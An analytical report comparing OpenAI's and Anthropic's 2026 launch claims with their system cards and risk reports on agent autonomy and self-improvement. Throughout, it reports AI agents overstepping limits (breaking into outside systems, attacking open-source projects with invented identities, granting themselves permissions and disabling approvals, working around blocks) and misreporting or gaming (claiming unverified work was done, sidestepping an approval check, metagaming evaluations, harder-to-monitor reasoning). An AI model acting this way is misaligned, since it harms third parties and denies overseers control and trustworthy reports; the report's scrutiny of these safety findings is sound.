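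Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the research model had probably reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston was not certain, because a Critical model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in this incident might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It never rated the research model Critical, and first gave that rating to Astra in September.

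The critics' other conclusion was about the February dispute. Johnston said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. The July intrusion closely fits OpenAI's definition of that ability. If OpenAI had kept using such a model widely among its staff, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading of the framework. After the incident, it deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

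However, the incident can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The agents also achieved far more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. They used enormous amounts of computing power and ran without the protections that OpenAI builds into its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

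The incident is better evidence against OpenAI's policy than against its finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that waits for evidence of long-range autonomy before applying safeguards, but has no good test for it, may get its first convincing evidence from a break-in. Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the test runs in July. The company calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

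But even if OpenAI had accepted the critics' reading in February, it could still have missed the agents in July, because the disputed requirement covers large-scale internal deployment and a test run may not count as deployment. In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power those runs need.

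OpenAI was slow to provide the clarification it promised in February. The newer Frontier Governance Framework doesn't resolve the dispute, because it doesn't attach particular safeguards to OpenAI's levels of cyber ability. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework when it rated Astra in September. Later that month, it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. By November it had at least changed its procedure, and it now lists alignment tests and close monitoring as safeguards for models that its staff use.

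### Do the statements contradict each other?

The table compares OpenAI's public claims with the card. None of the five pairs is a direct contradiction, although the third comes close.

| Launch claim | System card | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model builds games and apps "over the course of days" | OpenAI has no evidence yet of long-range autonomy | Different measures |
| The agent worked "autonomously over millions of tokens" | Irregular had to restart the agent when it stopped early | Selective omission |
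| Codex can do "nearly anything" that professionals do on a computer | The model is not equivalent to a mid-career research engineer | Selective omission |
| The model was "instrumental in creating itself" | The model does not reach High for self-improvement | Different measures |
| The model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" | OpenAI lacks definitive evidence that it reaches High | Different measures |

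The claim about days of work and the finding on long-range autonomy concern the same model on the same date, but they describe different properties. Building a game involves no opponent, and two finished games are enough to show that an agent can do it. Long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to complete something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI also mentioned the follow-up prompts right beside the word "autonomously", so a careful reader could see what kind of autonomy it meant.

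A customer who planned to leave Codex running all weekend would still want to know that the agent might stop and ask for help. OpenAI knew this from Irregular's tests but left it out of the launch post. The omission is minor, because Irregular's challenges were harder than most programming jobs and don't show how often the agent would stop for an ordinary customer. Readers also had a clue in the generic prompts, since "improve the game" had much the same effect as Irregular's restarts.

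The claim about "nearly anything" is harder to defend. A research engineer is a professional who works on a computer, and OpenAI ruled out in the card that the model was equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. The two statements avoid a direct contradiction only because OpenAI wrote "nearly" and didn't specify how well the model does the work. An agent might be able to attempt almost every task in a job and still do many of them badly.

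OpenAI's claim that the model helped to create itself reveals a gap in the card. The High threshold for self-improvement concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers as a group. OpenAI described this kind of effect in the launch post, a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams. In the card, it relied on two tests of separate tasks. The model did about as well as its predecessors at reproducing real changes to OpenAI's code, and slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The advertised acceleration may have been well below the threshold, and OpenAI gave no figure for it. But it was relevant evidence, and OpenAI should have discussed it when ruling out a High rating.

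Altman's remark describes the rating accurately but is misleading about the model's ability. OpenAI explained in both the launch post and the card that it gave the rating as a precaution.

The card is also internally inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, but it also interpreted the cyber range results as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy and reported CAISI's findings from runs of tens of hours. These results are some evidence, though they fall well short of proof, particularly given the model's failure on CyScenarioBench, so OpenAI would have been right to say that it didn't have enough evidence.

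The closest thing to a direct contradiction is between the card and the Preparedness Framework. On the more natural reading of the framework, OpenAI required safeguards for any model with High cyber ability that it used internally on a large scale. In the card, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber ability and acknowledged that its monitoring was not adequate for the report. The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI's internal use counted as large-scale, since the framework doesn't define the term. OpenAI didn't base its defence on that point, and it would have had difficulty arguing that the use was small after publishing a launch post about how much its own teams relied on Codex.

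## Does OpenAI's own evidence support selling GPT-6 Astra as an always-on agent?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its claims of long unsupervised work no longer lacked evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that the model's cyber skills and "ability to act autonomously" meant that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. Results from Irregular also pointed to autonomy. Astra completed nine of ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none.

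OpenAI's sales material and safety documents both say that Astra can work alone. OpenAI has good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but much weaker evidence that customers can safely leave it running for weeks.

### The launch claims

In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model does what its users and developer intend, including staying within the limits they set. OpenAI told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

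On September 29 OpenAI launched dots, its "always-on" agents "built to handle everything". Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after its user has left. It also asks for approval before sensitive actions, so an "always-on" agent may still have to stop and wait for its user several times a day.

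OpenAI's own results table undercuts the claim that Astra is the world's "most intelligent" model. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, while three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 62.1 and 65.7. Astra did lead on many of the other tests. The "most aligned" claim has some support, but the table contains only one alignment test that OpenAI also ran on another company's models. In that test of safety in computer use, Astra had a misbehaviour score of 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for the best Claude model. A single test that OpenAI designed and ran itself is weak evidence that Astra is the most aligned model in the world.

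OpenAI can support its more modest promise of "greater confidence". In one set of tests, it gave models ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in realistic office software. With the product's default rules on when to ask the user, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%. Astra's remaining failures were not all trivial. It made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the cases that tested for this. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work.

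### The "AGI era" and the finding on self-improvement

At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, Brockman was making a larger claim about autonomy than any in the launch post.

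In the card, OpenAI placed Astra below its indicative threshold for High ability in AI self-improvement, which is about as much help as a mid-career engineer would give each researcher. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41) on a test built from real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI warned that this didn't show Astra could design and run training at the largest scale.

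A system could outperform people at most valuable work and still be less useful to its own developer than a team of mid-career engineers if AI research were one of the exceptions, but that would be odd. The tests also leave out the model's wider effect on the company's research, as did those in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Axios reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, which is evidence about that effect.

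Brockman was expressing a personal belief without a fixed definition of AGI, so his remark can't be compared directly with the finding. A customer can't learn from the phrase "the AGI era" what an agent will finish or when it will need help.

OpenAI also made its finding slightly less clear. In the main text, it wrote that Astra's debugging result was below the High threshold, but in an appendix added on September 22, it wrote that the result was below the Critical threshold, which could also be true of a model that had reached High. The difference is probably an editing mistake.

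### Which results OpenAI put in the launch post

In the main part of the card, OpenAI reported three tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. In one, Auto-Review has just blocked a risky command, and the model can stop, find a safer way or try to get around the block. In another, the model runs into a barrier in its environment, such as an access-denied error or a content policy. For the third, OpenAI chose extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, an easier target outside the assignment from which the model could steal an answer.

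The table gives the results at maximum reasoning effort for these three tests, followed by three others from the card.

| Test | Sol | Astra | In the launch post? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get around an Auto-Review block | 5% | 0% | Yes |
| Persisting after a warning | 64% | 19% | No |
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% | Yes, with 48% for Sol |
| Attacking outsiders' software in AISI's simulation | Not reported | 12% | No |
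| Falsifying data in Apollo Research's simulation | 36% | 0.17% | No |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | No |

OpenAI's launch post includes the two results of zero but omits the 19% listed between them in the card. There are innocent explanations for the omission. The warnings in that test were mostly low-stakes, the test ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and 19% is still a large improvement on 64%. OpenAI also left out some flattering results, including a fall from 36% to 0.17% in Apollo's test, and the figure it gave for Sol on the honeypot made Astra's improvement look smaller than the card's figure would have. The post's table also includes some nonzero results for Astra, including 2.4% on computer use and a 4.2% rate of misleading claims about its own abilities.

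But the omission is harder to excuse because, after describing the Auto-Review result, OpenAI wrote that Astra's respect for restrictions in its environment was consistent with "other findings documented in our system card". In the card's most direct test of such restrictions, Astra ignored them about one time in five. OpenAI selectively omitted that result, which a business that had read "never" and "0%" would want to know before giving an agent access to its systems.

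AISI's result matters for a similar reason, because it tested nearly the same behavior as OpenAI's honeypot in another setting. OpenAI's launch post presented the honeypot as a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, while other models simulated everything Astra did. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the assignment. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and making useful contributions to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500.

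That drop suggests that Astra usually obeys a limit that someone has spelled out, which is encouraging for careful customers. But people buy an always-on agent so that they don't have to spell everything out, and for that use the result is less encouraging. AISI also found that Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems.

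### Why OpenAI revised the card on September 9

Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In the honeypot section, it explained that the test involved two planted services in unusually difficult exercises and was limited evidence about other tasks. The launch post reports the same 0% result without this warning.

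The card gives a second reason for caution, which is that a model sometimes reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI calls this metagaming. Good behaviour may then be a response to the test, and OpenAI says that results affected in this way can be treated like results from a test the model saw during training. It found significantly more metagaming in the honeypot test, which produced the zero that opens its launch post, than in its simulation of everyday work. Astra mostly wondered whether the exercise was impossible on purpose.

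Astra also expressed awareness that it was being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum reasoning. Apollo, which had three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

OpenAI's best evidence against this worry is a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and used another model to imitate the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. OpenAI also included the halving of serious flags in its shorter public safety overview.

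Thirty-four flags is about one per 1,600 tasks. A firm that set an agent 100 similar tasks a day could expect one flag roughly every 16 days. The estimate is rough because OpenAI's engineering work is unlike most customers' work. The simulation also covered only one turn per task, so it can't show what happens as errors accumulate over a long run.

In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, repair them and merge the repairs. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission across the chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions, leaving this always-on agent unsupervised.

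### How OpenAI tested dots

OpenAI ran several new tests in the dots harness and published the results in an appendix to the card on launch day. The main results are below, along with one for Astra outside that harness.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions or scope change during a task | Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes | One task and one change per episode |
| A series of tasks with different limits | Moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten | No series longer than 12 tasks |
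| Office work, selected for difficulty | Severe misalignment in 0.84% of cases | Not an estimate for ordinary use |
| Warnings (Astra, maximum reasoning) | Astra persisted in 17.4% of runs | Low stakes, and no product safeguards |
| Malicious emails | No successful attack among 16,600 | Simulated emails from an automated attacker |
| Misleading notifications | No misalignment in 151 tasks | Synthetic tasks |

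The first test matters because an owner may change their mind while a dot is working. OpenAI explicitly changed a permission in 17 of the 49 episodes, and dots responded correctly every time. The sample is small, so a dot that got one in ten such cases wrong would still have about a one-in-six chance of passing all 17 (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17). The four failures came from the other 32 episodes, and OpenAI says they involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do.

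The second test covers ambiguity and is the closest in the card to a dot's ordinary work. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one, all in the same persistent environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without anyone telling it, so it had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. None of the runs led to severe harm. A moderate violation was something like carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. For example, if the owner of the bicycle shop had a dot compare suppliers' prices and then answer customers' emails, the dot might tell a customer what the shop pays for brake pads.

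The most important finding in the appendix is that the rate increased with length, from 8.6% over seven tasks to 19.7% over twelve. If every task carried the same risk, the twelve-task rate would be about 14% (1 − 0.914^(12/7)). The risk per task may therefore rise as a dot accumulates more history that it can mix up, although chance could explain some of the difference. OpenAI notes that ordinary Codex sessions with many instructions can produce the same kind of mistake, and that giving the model an explicit reasoning budget improved the twelve-task result. But a dot that handles recurring work could complete twelve tasks in a morning, and OpenAI published no results for runs as long as a hundred tasks.

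The 0.84% is not a failure rate for customers, because OpenAI selected the cases most likely to go wrong, which raises the rate, and counted only severe misalignment, which lowers it. The figure is more useful for comparison. Astra's rate was similar in the ordinary Codex harness, so moving it into dots apparently didn't make it much more dangerous in single office tasks.

OpenAI also tested whether running for longer changes Astra's behaviour. It gave Astra simulated deadlines of four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours and a year, with a clock and a tool for waiting. Astra persisted against warnings in 17.2% of runs with the shortest deadline and 15.0% with the longest, so having more time did not make it more likely to persist. It was a little less honest under the simulated deadlines, failing to mention a broken search tool in 2.5% to 3.3% of runs, compared with 1.6% at maximum reasoning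 without a simulated deadline. No run actually lasted a year, and OpenAI cautions that Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower rate of persistence may only mean that it was less engaged.

Human testers tried to trick dots into leaking data or exceeding their instructions, and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its rules and retested some scenarios, including ones where the user had told a dot never to ask permission. It acknowledges known vulnerabilities remain but considers them hard to exploit, because most attacks needed elaborate preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques. But a user might naturally give very permissive instructions to an agent that is supposed to handle everything.

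OpenAI carried over Astra's biological and cyber risk ratings under the Preparedness Framework. The appendix includes no new assessment of self-improvement, although a dot may be more capable than the model alone because it can delegate work to other agents and has more time than the model had in some tests.

The appendix covers safety and doesn't measure how often dots finish their work. The closest evidence is in the launch post, where Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use. Both scores were the highest in OpenAI's comparison, but they are far from showing that Astra can do "everything".

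The results apply to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI updates its models quickly. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a GPT-6.1 model on the same day as dots. If OpenAI moves dots to a successor, customers can't rely on these numbers until it repeats the tests on the new model.

### Approval and monitoring while the user is away

OpenAI did tell customers that Astra would not decide everything alone. According to the launch post, in Codex it makes sensible assumptions about routine matters when the user doesn't reply, "but waits for your input on consequential decisions". This qualification appears in the same passage as the claim and fits the confirmation rules in the card. Its weak point is that the agent has to recognise which decisions are consequential. Auto-Review provides a second opinion, but it has trouble with the same kind of case.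 When OpenAI tested it on dots' work, it was somewhat worse at catching disallowed actions if the user's authorisation was ambiguous.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so harm can occur before OpenAI pauses the conversation, as the company says in the card. An owner at a desk might notice something wrong in the meantime, but one who is asleep while the agent works overnight will not.

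In the launch post, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and said it took the decline seriously, but the disclosure was incomplete. OpenAI attributed the finding to tests in which Astra was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. In the card, it also reported a decline in tests without that request. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Even a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions, the kind OpenAI uses in its products, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

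The tests of deliberate sabotage are somewhat reassuring. A specialised monitor with full visibility caught Astra nearly every time, and dots were no better at evading it. OpenAI's production monitor was less dependable and sometimes gave an incident too low a priority to alert the security team.

*Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that users will be able to control several dots. OpenAI tested whether a dot would follow improper instructions that a stranger's agent had left on a message board, and found that dots ignored the board completely. But someone running five dots on one business is more likely to have those dots contact each other than a stranger's agent. In internal testing, OpenAI saw agents working for the same user in Codex contact one another, but it noted in the card that its measurements did not capture how often this happens.

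## Do Anthropic's launch claims match its system cards and risk reports?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. In the launch post, Anthropic advertised more than a week of scientific research with little human help. It concluded in the system card, published the same day, that the model was not close to replacing the company's own researchers.

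Those two statements are compatible, as are most of the others compared below. But Anthropic's sales material leaves out weaknesses that its safety documents describe in detail, and its argument that its models remain below its AI research threshold weakened during 2026.

### What Anthropic advertised in June

Anthropic wrote that the new models could work autonomously "for longer than any previous Claude models". One of its examples came from the payments company Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in one day. A team would have needed over two months to do it by hand.

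The other examples came from Anthropic's own scientists. They gave Mythos 5 protein design software but "no human assistance", and found that it matched or beat skilled people. It chose where on a protein a drug should attach, ran the design tools and recovered from failures. Nine of the 14 target proteins yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was still investigating.

In genomics, Mythos 5 did over a week of "largely autonomous" work. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine-learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic says that people contributed only high-level input and that the model outperformed a recent one, published in *Science*, that was 100 times larger.

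A month later, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) featured Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. Fable 5 was the first Claude model Alberti would trust to leave running overnight.

### What would put a model over the threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models distinguishes two dangers from autonomy. One is a misaligned AI system in a high-stakes setting, meaning a system that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people on its own. Anthropic accepts that this description fits Mythos 5. It also calls Mythos 5 its most capable model on tests relevant to autonomy, "modestly exceeding" Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released to a limited group in April.

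The other danger is automated research and development. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model can cross this threshold in either of two ways:

- **Substitution.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI.

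Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had done neither.

### The evidence against substitution

Anthropic relied most on the experience of its staff, who had used Mythos 5 extensively before release. The model did not seem close to replacing them, "especially relatively senior ones". To support this, Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. The company gave examples of five kinds of failure.

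| What the model did | Uses affected, out of 886 |
| --- | --- |
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

The most common failure, stating a guess as fact, affected about one use in 22, so a firm that gave the model 20 similar jobs a day could expect roughly one such failure a day. Anthropic's work isn't typical of its customers' work, and another AI model did the counting, so the true rate for a customer could be quite different. Anthropic's human employees presumably state some guesses as facts too, but the company gave no comparable count for them.

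The individual cases give a better idea than the rates of what could happen overnight. In one, an employee asked the model to watch a software release. The model checked for one kind of error and reported "no error signal at all" while tens of thousands of errors accumulated under other names. An hour later it still found no reason to reverse the release. Once people knew about the problem, the model investigated and undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It later acknowledged that the employee had caught a real mistake three times in the same review by expressing doubt.

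In another case, the model tried to record an employee as the author of its code, because code written by an agent needed two approvals instead of one. A permission check blocked the attempt. The idea came from a note the model had written to itself in an earlier session, so an agent that keeps notes can repeat bad behavior from one session in the next.

Anthropic also described four sessions that it picked because their value was close to the median for that kind of work. They mostly went well, but in one, the model called its work verified and the employee then had to push it to run the final code from beginning to end.

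These failures are good evidence that Mythos 5 couldn't replace a research department, and good reasons not to leave it unsupervised with important work. Anthropic mentioned none of them in the launch post.

### The evidence against acceleration

Anthropic had weaker evidence on acceleration. It used to rely on a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one task. On one task, it made code for AI chips run about 431 times faster, where a 300-fold speed-up is equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic still publishes the scores but no longer bases its decision on them.

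It relied instead on the Anthropic ECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos Preview had jumped above the long-term trend with a score of 158.9. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which was above the old trend line by a similar amount. Anthropic took this to mean that progress had jumped once and then continued at its previous rate. But the two models came out about two months apart and the error ranges of their scores overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell from them whether progress jumped once or had begun to speed up.

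Anthropic's other evidence came from internal measures, including estimates of how much more productive AI made its staff. These showed an acceleration "well short" of a doubling, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement. Anthropic kept most of these measures private for competitive reasons, so readers of the card could not check the result.

METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It thought the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic correctly cited this as consistent with its own conclusion. But METR had also said that its tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability, and that it would need more time and information to give a more confident answer.

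One of Anthropic's safeguards suggests that it took seriously the possibility that Fable 5 could speed up AI development. The model has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests, and one of them blocks work on building frontier language models. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. In the launch post, it listed the classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, but not the one for building frontier models.

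### The June claims and findings side by side

| Launch claim | System card | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models work autonomously "for longer than any previous Claude models" | Mythos 5 modestly exceeds Mythos Preview on tests relevant to autonomy | Different measures |
| Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day | Claude reported work as done or verified when it wasn't in 16 of 886 uses | Selective omission |
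| Mythos 5 matches skilled protein designers with "no human assistance" | Getting the best scientific work from models still takes substantial expertise | Selective omission |
| Mythos 5 consistently produces "novel, compelling scientific hypotheses" | In biological and chemical tests, the model rarely produced genuinely novel approaches | Selective omission, close to a contradiction |
| Mythos 5 did over a week of "largely autonomous" genomics research | Mythos 5 is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers | Different measures |
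| Misaligned behaviour is "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8" | Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals | Selective omission |

The claim about hypotheses comes closest to directly contradicting the system card. Anthropic based it on blind comparisons in which its scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of its Opus models about 80% of the time. An independent laboratory's study also supported one of the ideas. In the card, however, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "rarely produced approaches reviewers considered genuinely novel". It gave the model's weakness at generating ideas as a main reason for placing it below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons.

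The launch post and the system card cover nearly the same model and date, although many of the card's testers used an earlier version. The conditions and the standard differ, however. Scientists can prefer one model's ideas to another's without finding either set very original, and a plausible mechanism for a bacterial protein is a smaller achievement than a workable plan for a new pathogen. But a research director who read "consistently" in the launch post would want to know that outside reviewers had seen mostly recombined knowledge.

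The protein claim has a similar problem. Anthropic wrote in the card that the best scientific results usually require substantial expertise in both the subject and AI, and that the model's abilities decline rapidly when its user guides it poorly. Specialists at Anthropic set up the protein study. "No human assistance" may describe the run accurately, but it leaves out the expertise that probably went into choosing the targets and supplying the tools. A small biotech firm without such specialists may get much worse results.

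Stripe's example is about speed, and nothing in the system card contradicts it. Anthropic didn't say how long Stripe's engineers spent checking the changes afterwards, which would matter a great deal to a company considering the same thing.

Alberti's trust in overnight runs is also compatible with the system card. It is one customer's judgement rather than a failure rate, and it concerns the model inside Devin, whose harness may catch errors that got through in Anthropic's own sessions.

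### How the argument changed after Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading model, the company's first Risk Report used a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and judged the conclusion inadequately supported and the survey weak evidence. Employees are poorly placed to notice how a model affects the pace of a whole company. METR expected Anthropic to change the report, and updated its review to cover the changes.

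Mythos Preview then broke the trend in April. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic accepted that the model's abilities had grown faster than before but attributed this to advances by human researchers. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 couldn't have crossed a threshold that Mythos Preview had not, because they were less capable. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, so in June Anthropic had to make a new case that the threshold had not been crossed.

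By August the margin was smaller. In its second Risk Report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A security blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

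Over these six months, the argument moved from what the model could not do to how much it was speeding up Anthropic's work. Outsiders can test claims about what the model can't do by giving it a hard enough task, but they need to see Anthropic's records to check claims about the speedup.

By June 2026, when its policy was at version 3.3, Anthropic had also rewritten its thresholds, replacing AI R&D-4, the 2025 threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher, with one based on the danger from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic calls the new definition "similar in spirit" and believes that several past models would meet it. The change therefore made Anthropic more willing to say that a threshold applied, since it no longer had to ask whether Claude was as good as a junior employee. The change also removed the test that would have been easiest to compare with a launch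 post about replacing weeks of skilled work.

The policy now puts less weight on thresholds in general. If Anthropic believes its safeguards keep a risk low, it may give less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What METR found when it looked inside

Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but had not done so in August. METR supplied an outside review in November, as part of a much larger study for which it took no payment.

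METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an eleven-week study based on internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and on interviews with about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own index, it estimates that the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

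The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that other ways of treating the benchmarks produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

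Anthropic's threshold applies only to the speedup due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). For AI alone to double the pace, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times its old level (1 + 1/0.8). METR's central estimate is below that, but its confidence interval extends well above it.

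A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By that date Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for over a month. In June, when METR had far less information, it had called the same model's progress roughly on trend.

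Readers can't fully judge this disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out information that could help competitors. That concern is legitimate, and Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access at all, but the public can't check the most important part of the determination.

### The incidents on real systems

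From July to October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems when they should not have. In the first group, models broke into organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 was among the models involved. In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, from evaluations and internal use, in which models took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

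In June, Anthropic had recorded that last behavior in nine of the 886 everyday uses. The incidents showed that it could affect people who had never agreed to deal with an AI agent.

The safety documents did change in response. On June 25 Anthropic had corrected the Mythos 5 card, which called alignment risk "low", to match its actual assessment of "very low". In the August Risk Report it raised the rating to "low". The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic did so because it had become less certain "in light of recent incident disclosures".

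### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic launched an upgrade. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models had settled two unsolved questions about black holes, created three working electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in only 30 hours. Anthropic also said they had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. TechRadar's headline, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, quotes a comparison with a senior grade of engineer.

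Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, is more specific about autonomy. Anthropic says its testing showed the model can "run ambiguous engineering work for days" and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies of the model that each handle part of a job. The company also promotes the model for machine-learning research, saying that it runs experiments, improves results and verifies each change "without much pushing".

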